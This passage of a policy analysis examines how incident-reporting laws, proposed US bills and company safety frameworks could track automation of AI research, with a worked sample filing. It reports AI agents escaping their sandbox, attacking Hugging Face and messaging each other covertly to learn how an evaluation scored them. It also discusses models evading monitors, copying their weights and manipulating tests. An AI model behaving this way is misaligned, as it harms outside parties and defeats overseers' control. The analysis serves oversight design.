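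The remaining question is whether the agents deceived anyone. They clearly got past OpenAI's controls, but a program can break out of a closed environment without deception. METR's investigation, published in August, found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, which looks more like concealment. METR also thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI could therefore argue that they did not aim to subvert its monitoring, although agents can subvert monitoring while pursuing another goal.

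The exception for evaluations probably would not have helped OpenAI, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this test measured the agents' ability to hack. It would be harder to show that the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law lists both autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from the developer's control, but a risk is catastrophic only if the event could also cause mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. An attack on one hosting company does not establish that by itself.

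California probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident, but the law's wording on deception leaves real doubt. A cautious lawyer would have advised the company to file a report. The recommendations Governor Newsom released in November include wider incident reporting. Removing the injury condition for loss-of-control incidents would be an obvious way to achieve that.

The EU's rules are uncertain for a different reason. An attack on another company's systems fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fairly well. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. But the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it reaches the market, and these models had not been released. That exemption does not cover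 testing in real-world conditions. One could argue that this was such testing because the agents attacked a real company, or that it was not because nobody had planned it as a real-world test. It is also unclear whether the intrusion caused any of the harms in the Act's own definition.

The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. If the agents had stopped after taking over OpenAI's cluster, no outside company would have had anything to disclose. Most failures in an automated pipeline would probably stay inside the developer's systems in this way. An agent might corrupt a dataset, alter an experiment or use chips without permission, and only the developer could notice.

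### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would remove the injury condition. Loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident even if it hurt no one, as would unauthorized access to a model's weights. The developer would have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report by July 23, three days after its discovery on July 20.

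Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill that same day, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

Removing the injury condition creates its own problems because the bill does not define "loss of control". An agent that carries on for a minute after someone tells it to stop is briefly out of control, and a company with thousands of agents might see this every day. If every case counted, the Under Secretary would receive many trivial reports, but letting companies decide which cases were serious would give them back some of the discretion that the bill takes away. The Under Secretary can require more information in incident reports by regulation, but the bill does not expressly authorize the office to set a minimum size for reportable incidents.

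Reportable events include unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights, which could cover automated training pipelines. If an agent changed a frontier model's weights in a training run that nobody had approved, the developer would arguably have to report it within 72 hours. But the company decides what its agents may do. If it gave them standing permission to train, the same run would be authorized and would not have to be reported. A company would then file fewer of these reports as it gave its agents more freedom, which is the opposite of what someone tracking automation would want.

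The bill's provisions on internal use follow the state laws with some changes. A large developer's public framework would have to explain how the company uses its risk assessments to decide whether to use a model internally. This would apply to any internal use, while New York's wording covers only extensive use. However, the bill omits New York's requirement to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use and from models that circumvent oversight. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks and could perhaps restore this one.

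Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, at least every three months unless the two sides agreed on another schedule. The small change from "any assessment" to "an assessment" makes it harder for a developer to claim that it had nothing to summarize. A company would count as large only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would not have to send summaries.

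Every frontier developer would face penalties, including those too small to owe the summaries. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the maximum as $1 million per violation per day. It also describes a proposed power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's internal use after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and a new finding could renew the final order. This power could make companies more nervous about what they report.

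The bill's effect on state law is unsettled. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the clause's targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws survive. A new outline that Trahan released on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that version, a state could keep a wider definition or a shorter deadline. The full text of the new version had not been published by the end of November.

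The bill has made little visible progress. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped that month for a hearing in November and thought a combined package of AI bills might reach the floor in December. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is a Democrat, so the idea has a sponsor in the new majority, but the text could change substantially. The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a separate bill, would also require certain developers to report to the Commerce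 Department.

### A year without an incident

At a hypothetical large developer, staff approve every training run in January. By December, the developer's AI agents design and launch 90% of its experiments, and a second model approves most changes to the training pipeline. Nobody is hurt, no model weights leave the company, and as far as anyone can tell, the agents follow instructions.

Under the California and New York rules, this company would file no incident reports. It would submit four summaries of its risk assessments, and might honestly conclude in all four that the risk from internal use remained low. If it released a model, it would publish a report on the model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments, with no figures on who had done the research.

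The public might still learn of the change if the company's framework had promised that a person would review every training run. The company would have to amend that promise before breaking it, then publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A reader who compared the two versions could work out roughly what had happened. This works only if the promise was specific, and the need to justify changes later gives the company a reason to keep its promises vague.

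The questions Charnock and colleagues propose would reveal much more. They apply to any model, released or not, that does privileged work such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models.

Charnock and colleagues would ask what kinds of task these models do, whether they generally work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Over the year, the invented company's models would go from working unsteered for minutes to working unsteered for days, and its experts would go from reviewing every change to reviewing a small fraction. A regulator would see this in the company's answers without waiting for an accident. Charnock and colleagues would also ask how the experts review changes, which could help expose bulk approvals.

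A company would also report what share of its internal inference compute goes to models doing privileged work. It would give scores on a few tests relevant to AI research after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. It would state which uses it forbids, such as letting a model modify its own weights, and whether it has tested models' ability to consistently fool its monitors. A description of safeguards is not enough by itself. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

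Some of the answers would go out of date quickly. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the most capable models may be close to the top of the suggested tests. Scores with little room to rise are a poor measure of progress. The figures on steering and review should stay useful for longer, because they describe how the company works and do not depend on a test's difficulty.

Publishing all this could help competitors copy a pipeline, and news that one laboratory had moved much of its computing to internal research could push others to do the same. Like Toner and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only general summaries and keep the details for regulators or trusted outside reviewers. They admit that a regulator may still be troubled by what it reads, but they think a developer gains from finding problems early. That is true when the developer can fix the problem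 easily, but it is less convincing if the fix is to put people back into the pipeline and fall behind a competitor.

New York may be able to ask some of these questions without another law. Its act gives the new office a general power to make rules and provides that it "may consider" further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Since that phrase appears in a section on rulemaking, it would be strange to read it as letting the office consider requirements but not impose them, though a company could argue this. A company could more plausibly object that the act deals with catastrophic risk, while the share of pipeline changes that people review only describes how the company works. The office could answer that it cannot judge a developer's assessment of internal risk without knowing how much of the work anyone checks.

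## Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold would require a report once tests or ordinary use show that a model can do a stated amount of AI research, regardless of what the model cost to train or whether anything has gone wrong. No law in force seems to set such a threshold. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed one in Congress, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set similar thresholds for themselves.

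### The case for ability

The company that ran 5,000 small experiments stayed below the American computation thresholds. If those experiments had led to a model that could run a research laboratory by itself, a capability threshold would still have covered that model. It would also cover an equally able model that a rival trained for a tenth of the price, but not a much larger model that was poor at research.

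A government would also do better to hear about a model's research ability before other dangerous abilities appear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, warns that automated AI research could make all the other threats it lists, such as help with biological weapons, develop very quickly. A government that waited for a model to show a dangerous ability in biology might then have little time to prepare.

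IFP thinks concrete thresholds might make political compromise easier. People disagree about slowing AI research partly because they make different predictions about how far automation can go. Someone who expects automation to stall before it reaches a threshold gives up little by accepting a duty that applies only if the threshold is reached.

The price is a later warning than a computation threshold can give, since nobody can test a model before it exists.

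### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran introduced his bill, H.R. 9477, in the US House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) showed it in the Energy and Commerce Committee that summer with no amendments, and two California Democrats became cosponsors in August. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Moran wanted a separate bill because he thought it could win bipartisan support and move faster than a broad package, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

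Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would first have to set "capability or other thresholds" to identify models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and designate those models and their developers. The words "or other" would also allow a test based on computation. In setting the thresholds, the Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things that the bill makes reportable.

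This is somewhat circular, because Commerce needs to know what a model can do to designate it, but only the developers of designated models have to tell Commerce what their models can do. The Secretary could avoid this problem by designating a whole class, such as every model above a certain score on a research test. If the Secretary designated models by name instead, the list would mostly contain models Commerce had already heard of, and a company's unreleased research model might not be on it. The definition of a covered model, one "designated by the Secretary", seems to allow either method.

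A covered developer would have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. The list in the US House of Representatives text includes theft of model weights, behaviour that suggests a model is trying to evade oversight or resist shutdown, and capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It also includes near misses, so a developer would have to report an agent's attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server that failed only because the network was down.

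An incident can be reportable under the bill even if it injures no one. If the bill had been in force in July and had covered OpenAI's unreleased models, the attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have been reportable as an attempt to gain unauthorized access to systems. OpenAI would have had seven days to report it, until 27 July. The bill excludes some behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, but this exclusion would probably have helped OpenAI no more than California's similar exception.

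Commerce would have 48 hours after receiving a report to inform congressional leaders and the chairs of six committees if the report concerned an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to Require Reporting of Critical AI Incidents*, a press release from the congressman's office, lists evidence that a model can autonomously improve itself among the cases that would go to Congress this quickly, but the bill's text does not. A model that doubled the speed of a company's research might matter enormously without presenting an imminent risk of harm. Commerce's only deadline for informing Congress of such a report is 30 days after the developer files a supplement to its first report, so Congress might never hear about it if the developer doesn't file one.

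The bill exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would not see them. Agencies could use the reports to respond to a danger, but no government could use them to regulate or punish the developer, except for breaking the reporting rule itself. These protections should make companies more willing to report. However, an official who learned from a report that a laboratory had stopped reviewing its agents' work could not use the report to impose new duties on that laboratory. A company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million, and each further day would count as a separate offence.

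### "When unprompted"

The clause on AI research is narrower than the clauses around it. For cyberattacks and weapons, a developer must report a capability whether or not anyone has seen the model use it. For research, a developer must report only if there is evidence that a model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability" to automate work on advanced AI systems, such as research, engineering or testing, or to speed it up materially. The developer must report this only if it also knows or reasonably believes that the ability could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

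The bill does not define "unprompted". Read literally, it describes a model that starts AI research although nobody asked it to. Almost nothing in an automated pipeline would qualify, because somebody gave the agents a goal. Even the agents in Anthropic's weak-supervisor experiment worked on a problem that people had chosen. On this reading, a company could automate all its research and never have to report it under this clause, as long as an employee gave the first instruction. The clause would mainly cover a model that began research without permission, which the clause on evading control might already cover.

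A looser reading would treat a model as unprompted if a person gave it a broad goal and no help with the steps. That fits the press release, which refers to a model that can "autonomously accelerate" AI development. But this reading doesn't settle how much help a model can get and still count as unprompted. If an engineer answers one question during a three-day project, the agent has probably still worked unprompted in any useful sense, but it hasn't if she corrects its plan every hour. Agents also give each other instructions, and the bill doesn't specify whether an agent that takes instructions only from other agents counts as prompted.

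The word could also exclude tests that push a model to show what it can do, much as the clause on evasion excludes some elicited behaviour. Only ordinary work would then count, not test scores. This reading would make the clause useful, but if Moran meant it, he could have repeated the evasion clause's wording. The looser reading seems closest to his stated purpose and the literal one closest to the text, so Commerce would have to settle the matter in its guidelines.

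"Materially" is hard to apply because a large gain on one task can be a small gain overall. The 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test of training code is a good example. Suppose that this kind of work takes up a tenth of the time a team needs to produce a model. After the speedup, the team needs this fraction of its former time:

> 0.9 + 0.1 / 52 ≈ 0.902

The team is now about 11% faster. The bill mentions shorter timelines for more capable systems only as an example of what counts. It also lists engineering separately from research, which suggests that a large enough effect on engineering alone could be material. A developer might then have to report the 52-fold speedup, though the 11% gain may not be enough if the test is the effect on AI development as a whole.

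The word "demonstrated" conflicts with "unprompted". A test is the easiest way to demonstrate an ability, but someone has to prompt a model to take a test, so if the clause is read literally, no test result would satisfy it. Ordinary work can also provide evidence, but if agents finish a project in two weeks, the company can only estimate how long its staff would have needed without them. Randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without agents would give a better estimate, but few companies would withhold agents from half their projects just to determine whether they must report to the government.

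The bill softens this by requiring evidence and a reasonable belief, not proof. It would also let the Secretary add reportable capabilities by regulation, so Commerce could write a better research clause without going back to Congress.

### The companies' own lines

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each use two kinds of test for advanced research automation. One is whether AI could replace the researchers, and the other is whether progress has sped up. These thresholds are company commitments, and the companies can rewrite them.

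| Company and version | Replacing researchers | Faster progress | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Twice the normal rate, plausibly due in large part to automation | Public risk reports, with redactions, that at least one outside party reviews |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 ("Critical" level) | An agent better than human research scientists | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Evidence that safeguards are sufficient |
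| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Models could do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Substantially faster than historical rates | Google "aims" to tell governments about a material risk that it has not mitigated |

Reaching its capability threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop work, except under some commitments that depend on what competitors do. Its plans for this level include ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It had launched the security projects by April, according to Anthropic (2026). The policy describes its roadmap goals as public goals against which the company will grade itself, so they are weaker than promises.

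Another threshold in the same policy fits automated pipelines more closely. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors. Anthropic promises to describe the risk in its published reports, regardless of any speedup.

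OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has a lower level, "High", for a model that helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to the Critical level. The framework called for halting further development until it did. This consequence is stricter than Anthropic's, and the Critical level requires a much bigger speedup than Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these levels may not last.

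Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) would require a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before Google released a model at either of the framework's research levels or put it to high-risk internal use. Further development could continue without one. Google also recommends stronger security at each level, with the strongest for full automation. The framework's disclosure clause applies only if Google finds a material, unmitigated risk to public safety. If Google fully automated its research and judged its safeguards adequate, the clause would not call for it to inform any government.

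California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but this requirement may not cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company handles its duties under the law in a separate document. Anthropic would therefore not necessarily violate SB 53 by failing to keep a commitment in the policy.

### What a twofold speedup means

Anthropic's threshold for faster progress is the most precise of the three. An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, without making clear whether this meant doubling researchers' output or the rate at which models improve. In April 2026, the company said it meant the rate of improvement.

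The difference is large. Anthropic gives an example in which a developer's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year. Together they have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power. Twice the rate of progress means two normal years in one:

> normal year: 3 × 3 = 9
>
> doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81

If automation improves algorithms but cannot make chips arrive sooner, computing power still grows threefold. Reaching the threshold then requires a 27-fold improvement in algorithms, equal to three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Even if its researchers became twice as productive, the company could fall well short.

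Anthropic would compare the new rate with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest rate it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to still faster progress. Plausibility is a low standard, which partly offsets the strict requirement on speed.

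Even so, the cause of an acceleration could be hard to determine. Suppose the company buys far more chips, so that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow ninefold in a year. The total gain is again 81-fold, but extra spending on chips accounts for half of the acceleration. Anthropic could reasonably call the other half substantial and say the threshold had been crossed. It could also argue that without the spending, the pace of progress would have fallen far short of doubling.

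Anthropic found in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had not reached the threshold. The model's research abilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, and Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. It also found no dramatic acceleration due to AI. The company's own figures for August, in which none of its research work was at AL5, are consistent with the judgement about substitution but don't show how fast its models were improving.

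The evidence on speed is less settled. According to IFP, Anthropic's measurements suggest that its Mythos models began a new, higher trend in capabilities, but Epoch AI's benchmarking did not show this. A new trend need not be twice as steep as the old one, so Anthropic's finding may well be right. But a regulator who wrote the twofold test into law would first have to choose whose measurements to use.

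### Who runs the test, and how hard they try

In each of the three policies, the company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. It has reasons to decide that it has not, since crossing can bring expensive security work and awkward questions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of Google's policy, welcomes several of the policy's changes but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

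Outsiders have disagreed about such a judgement in the case of OpenAI's cybersecurity levels. After the Hugging Face attack, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that OpenAI owed a much fuller explanation if such an attack did not count as Critical. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) also reports a more cautious view, that the Critical level might require a more severe break-in, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Both views are defensible. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had crossed the Critical threshold, even though the attack was public and its victim could describe it. They would have much less evidence if the disputed ability were AI research inside the company.

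Anthropic has acknowledged the same difficulty. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in its policy, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that releasing the model was correct but that the process behind the release was breaking down. Two weeks after its February statement, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, and it now says that outside parties should ultimately decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

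An honest tester can also get the wrong answer by not trying hard enough. Suppose a model solves a research problem on 10% of its attempts. If it tries 20 times, and a program can recognize a correct answer, its chance of solving the problem at least once is:

> 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

This assumes that the attempts are independent, which probably overstates the effect, but even a weaker effect could move a model across a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

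Better tools have a similar effect. Google expects faster AI research to come more from systems of models built into a company's workflow than from any single model. The same model could then meet the threshold in a laboratory that has spent a year building tools around it, but not in one that hasn't. A rule aimed at automated pipelines should probably test the whole system. Google's framework partly does this by letting the company use its own record of accelerating research as evidence, on the grounds that nobody else is likely to try harder to speed up AI research.

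Anthropic warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. By the time a model reaches Anthropic's research threshold, AI systems might also be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, so some of the evidence that the threshold has not been crossed could come from the systems being assessed.

A test based on actual progress avoids some of these problems but detects acceleration late. Google's acceleration level applies once a model "has been used" to speed up development and progress has substantially accelerated. If a company releases a model every four months and needs three releases to trust a new trend, it would confirm a doubling in the pace of progress only after a year, when it had already made two years' progress at the old pace. Anthropic's policy accounts for this delay by counting a doubling that the company expects as well as one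 that it observes.

### Government tests and reasonable belief

Government testing would leave less of the judgement to the company. In June 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to expand federal testing of advanced models before their wider release. The tests are voluntary and focus on cybersecurity and national security. A model that a company keeps for its own research might never be tested.

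Testing research ability would also be expensive. A federal laboratory would need access to the model, enough chips to run real experiments, and tools comparable to the developer's own. With poor tools it would tend to underestimate the model, and a company could then cite the government's result as proof that it had nothing to report. IFP, which considers policymakers poorly equipped to measure these changes, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. CAISI could spend less by watching the company run its own test and checking that the company made a serious attempt.

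Requiring developers to report what they believe addresses the problem that proof may come late. Under Moran's bill, a developer that reasonably believed its model met the research clause could not wait a year for the trend to become clear. It could send what it knew within seven days and correct the report later, and Commerce would have to design the rules to allow for incomplete early reports. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar for cybersecurity in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a new model. It had reached that conclusion one day earlier.

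However, Moran's wording depends on what a developer "reasonably believes", so one that never ran the tests might have no belief to report. New York's incident rule is better on this point because it also covers what a developer has learned. Commerce would need some reason to investigate, but it could then use its proposed powers to inspect records and summon witnesses, and might find that engineers had been telling each other for months that agents did most of their work.

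The stricter alternative is to require a report when a developer can no longer confidently rule the ability out, as OpenAI did by choice. Companies would then have a reason to test thoroughly, because not knowing whether a model has the ability would no longer excuse them from reporting. Regulators would also receive reports about models that turned out to be well below the threshold, which seems acceptable if there are only a handful of developers and each files once per new model. If Commerce also dropped "when unprompted", Anthropic might have had to report as early as February 2026, when it struggled to rule out reaching its own threshold.

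## Regular filings on how much research is automated

A government can learn how much AI research is automated most directly by asking companies for figures at fixed intervals. Companies then must report whether or not anything has gone wrong, and nobody has to decide first whether a model has crossed a threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a detailed proposal of this kind in August 2026 and returned to the subject in October. In September, Chan and colleagues urged governments to consider standardized reporting.

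### Why ask before anything has happened

According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's research work that AI did largely by itself, with a person supervising, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. If the company had been required to file each March, it would have reported 1%, and that figure would have stayed on record until the following spring. Quarterly filings would have shown officials that the share was rising.

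Anthropic chose its own measure and published it voluntarily. Other companies describe similar changes in words. OpenAI reports AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and Google says it uses AI in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task". Readers can't tell from these statements which of the three companies has automated the most. A standard form would at least require them to answer the same question.

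ARI also sees a reason to start early, because people oversee less of the research as AI does more of it. The chance to set up reporting therefore shrinks as the need for it grows. Chan and colleagues add that people who participate less in research could lose the expertise to find and fix problems. For example, engineers who had stopped reading their company's training code two years before a regulator first asked about it might struggle to judge whether the remaining checks worked well.

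People who doubt that automation will lead to runaway progress should want the figures too. ARI hopes regular filings will build evidence on whether the feedback loop accelerates or stalls. If agents did more and more of the work over three years while models improved at the same pace as before, that would help the doubters' case.

### The August blueprint

Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance* presents the blueprint as a response to cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. However, a company that meets the blueprint's computation and spending tests must file on automation at regular intervals, whether or not an incident occurs. The schedule is the same whether a company's agents do 2% of the work or 90%. Congress could therefore require companies to report how much work they automate without first agreeing on how much automation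 is dangerous.

The duty falls on the developer as a whole, not on each model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026), about which systems the government should review, explains that the group prefers this approach because a frontier system gets its abilities from a combination of the underlying model, computing power and scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and instructions). The same reasoning suits an automated pipeline, because a company can get much more research out of an existing model by giving it better tools and more chips.

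Each quarterly filing would contain figures in four categories. The blueprint names only one, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. Congress would define the categories broadly in the statute, so they would still fit if companies changed how they develop AI. The regulator would set the subcategories, the measurement rules and the filing deadlines.

In each category, the main figure would be the share of computing power that went to autonomous work. A company can calculate this from records of what its chips were doing, and an examiner can check those records. ARI would accept the company's own estimates only as a supplement. Its example is researcher-equivalent hours, presumably the time human researchers would have needed to do the agents' work, which has to be estimated because no human did it.

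The filing would also give review-sampling rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. A rate can mislead by itself, since a company could count bulk approvals as reviews. ARI therefore pairs the rates with a test of whether oversight is meaningful. The test has at least four conditions:

- People can intervene in a system's outputs or actions before these enter the wider research work, and they do.
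- The volume and speed of the outputs still let a supervisor properly assess each separate action.
- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
- The review procedures ensure that people keep material control over the system's autonomous decisions.

A bulk approval fails the second condition. A review may fail the third if the reviewer sees an agent's finished code but not the instructions that agent received from other agents. The fourth seems to rule out letting people comment on a change that the pipeline will adopt regardless.

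The first condition is hard to apply. If reviewers never step in, they may be approving everything without reading it, or the agents may have made no mistakes worth stopping. One way to tell which is true would be to plant known errors among the outputs and have the company report how many its reviewers caught.

A company that discovered a material shift in automation between quarterly filings would have four business days to report it. ARI adapts both kinds of filing from securities law. The early filing would include measures of the increase in automation and any responses it had triggered under the company's own safety framework. Every framework would have to cover automated AI research and set thresholds and planned responses for it. For example, a company that had promised to add human reviewers at a certain level of automation would use the filing to tell the government that it had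 reached that level.

The filings would be confidential, except for public summaries in the safety, evaluation and oversight category. If a filing raised concerns, the regulator could examine the company's records, and its findings could lead to stricter reporting duties or show that the company had broken its own framework. ARI would penalize knowingly false statements and failure to keep the required records, but not a truthful disclosure alone. It would also protect companies that found and corrected their own errors in good faith. A company could therefore admit that nobody reviewed its training data without being fined for the admission, which should make honest answers more likely.

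### The October proposal and the task force

The October proposal focuses on disclosure. PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026) reports that major developers would have to disclose whether they use their own technology to develop new models, and how extensively. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already say they do, so the useful part of their answers would be the extent of that use. Reporting it usefully depends on a common measure, and the August blueprint offers compute shares and review rates.

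DiMolfetta notes that the proposal came while a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was shaping the government's relationship with developers. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton has made incident reporting a central priority and is considering making it mandatory. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.

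The White House's plans so far are poorly suited to regular filings on automation. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* quotes it as wanting laboratories to notify the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A gradual rise in automation could only come under "other issues", and only on a loose reading.

### A sample filing

Suppose the blueprint is law and an invented developer, Pellam, files for January to March. The first three category names are invented too.

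| Category | Chip-hours | Autonomous chip-hours | Compute share | Autonomous outputs | Examined by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 60 million | 27 million | 45% | 40,000 | 2,000 (5%) |
| Training data | 20 million | 14 million | 70% | 90,000 | 900 (1%) |
| Training code and main runs | 110 million | 11 million | 10% | 5,000 | 2,500 (50%) |
| Safety, evaluation and oversight | 10 million | 4 million | 40% | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) |
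| Total | 200 million | 56 million | 28% | 145,000 | 6,400 (4.4%) |

An output here is one finished piece of work, such as an experiment, a batch of data or a change to the code. Pellam also estimates that its agents did 900,000 researcher-equivalent hours of work, about as much as 1,700 people working full-time for the quarter.

The rows are more useful than the totals because they show that people examined half of the changes to training code and main runs but only 1% of the training data, although both affect the next model. A regulator would probably ask why, and Pellam might reply that a program checks every answer in its mathematics data, so people have little to add. That is a good answer for mathematics but not for examples of sound research judgement, which no program can reliably mark.

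Pellam has four people reviewing experiments. Over 65 working days, each examined about eight a day, which left an hour for each one. To examine all 40,000, each reviewer would have needed to examine about 154 a day, at three minutes apiece. On a strict reading, Pellam fails ARI's second condition, because there are too many actions for its reviewers to assess each one. Almost any company with thousands of agents would fail it too. But asking for a sampling rate makes sense only if people check a sample, so the regulator would have to say what kind of sample is good enough.

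It would also have to define autonomous work. Of the 27 million autonomous chip-hours spent on experiments, 3 million ran the agents themselves, and the other 24 million ran experiments that agents had launched without a person's approval. If only the chip-hours that ran agents counted, the compute share would be 5%, not 45%. The blueprint's wording could support either figure, and figures from two companies that chose differently would not be comparable. The regulator could ask for both.

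### A change between filings

On Monday 3 May, Pellam lets a second model approve the agents' changes to training code and main runs. People now examine 5% of these changes instead of 50%. The agents no longer have to wait for reviewers, so they do more work, and their share of the chip-hours in this category rises from 10% to 22%. The staff who prepare the filings do not notice until Thursday 20 May.

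Under the blueprint's main text, the four business days start at discovery, so Pellam would have until Wednesday 26 May. Under a table in the same document, they start at the change itself. On that reading, Pellam missed its deadline on Friday 7 May, 13 days before the staff responsible for filing knew there was anything to report. ARI probably meant discovery, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. But Pellam's engineers made the change on purpose, so a regulator could argue that the company knew about it from the first day. Pellam would answer that the engineers knew about the new procedure but not its effect on the figures. A duty to calculate the shares every week would weaken this argument.

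Whether Pellam has to file early depends on the meaning of "material", which the blueprint does not define with a number. If the company's total computing stays the same, the rise in this one category takes Pellam's overall share from 28% to about 35%. Pellam would not have to file early under a rule that required it after an overall rise of ten percentage points, but it would if the rule applied the same threshold to any one category.

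Neither rule would count the fall in human review from 50% to 5%, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know. The blueprint describes the early filing as containing measures of automation gains, which a company could take to mean only the agents' share of the work. Pellam has arguably automated the reviewing too, which would be a material shift in automation. The regulator should probably count a large fall in any review rate as a material change, even if the agents do no more than before.

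A low threshold could trigger unnecessary early filings. Suppose Pellam's staff start a training run that uses 300 million chip-hours in one quarter. The autonomous share in that category drops from 10% to under 3%, although the agents are doing the same work. When the run ends, the share returns to 10%, and a rule that treated every rise of five points as material would require an early filing. With a high threshold, a company could go from 28% to 64% in a year, at three points a month, without ever having to file early. Its quarterly filings would still show the rise, which is a good reason to require both kinds.

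Without the number, it is hard to judge how much work the early filings would involve. ARI argues for delegating the details because broad categories in the statute will outlast changes in how companies develop AI. That is sensible for the measurement rules, which may need frequent revision. It is less convincing for materiality, because each company would decide for itself which changes to report until the regulator acts. Congress could put a provisional number in the statute and let the regulator change it after a year of filings.

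### What a fuller set of indicators would include

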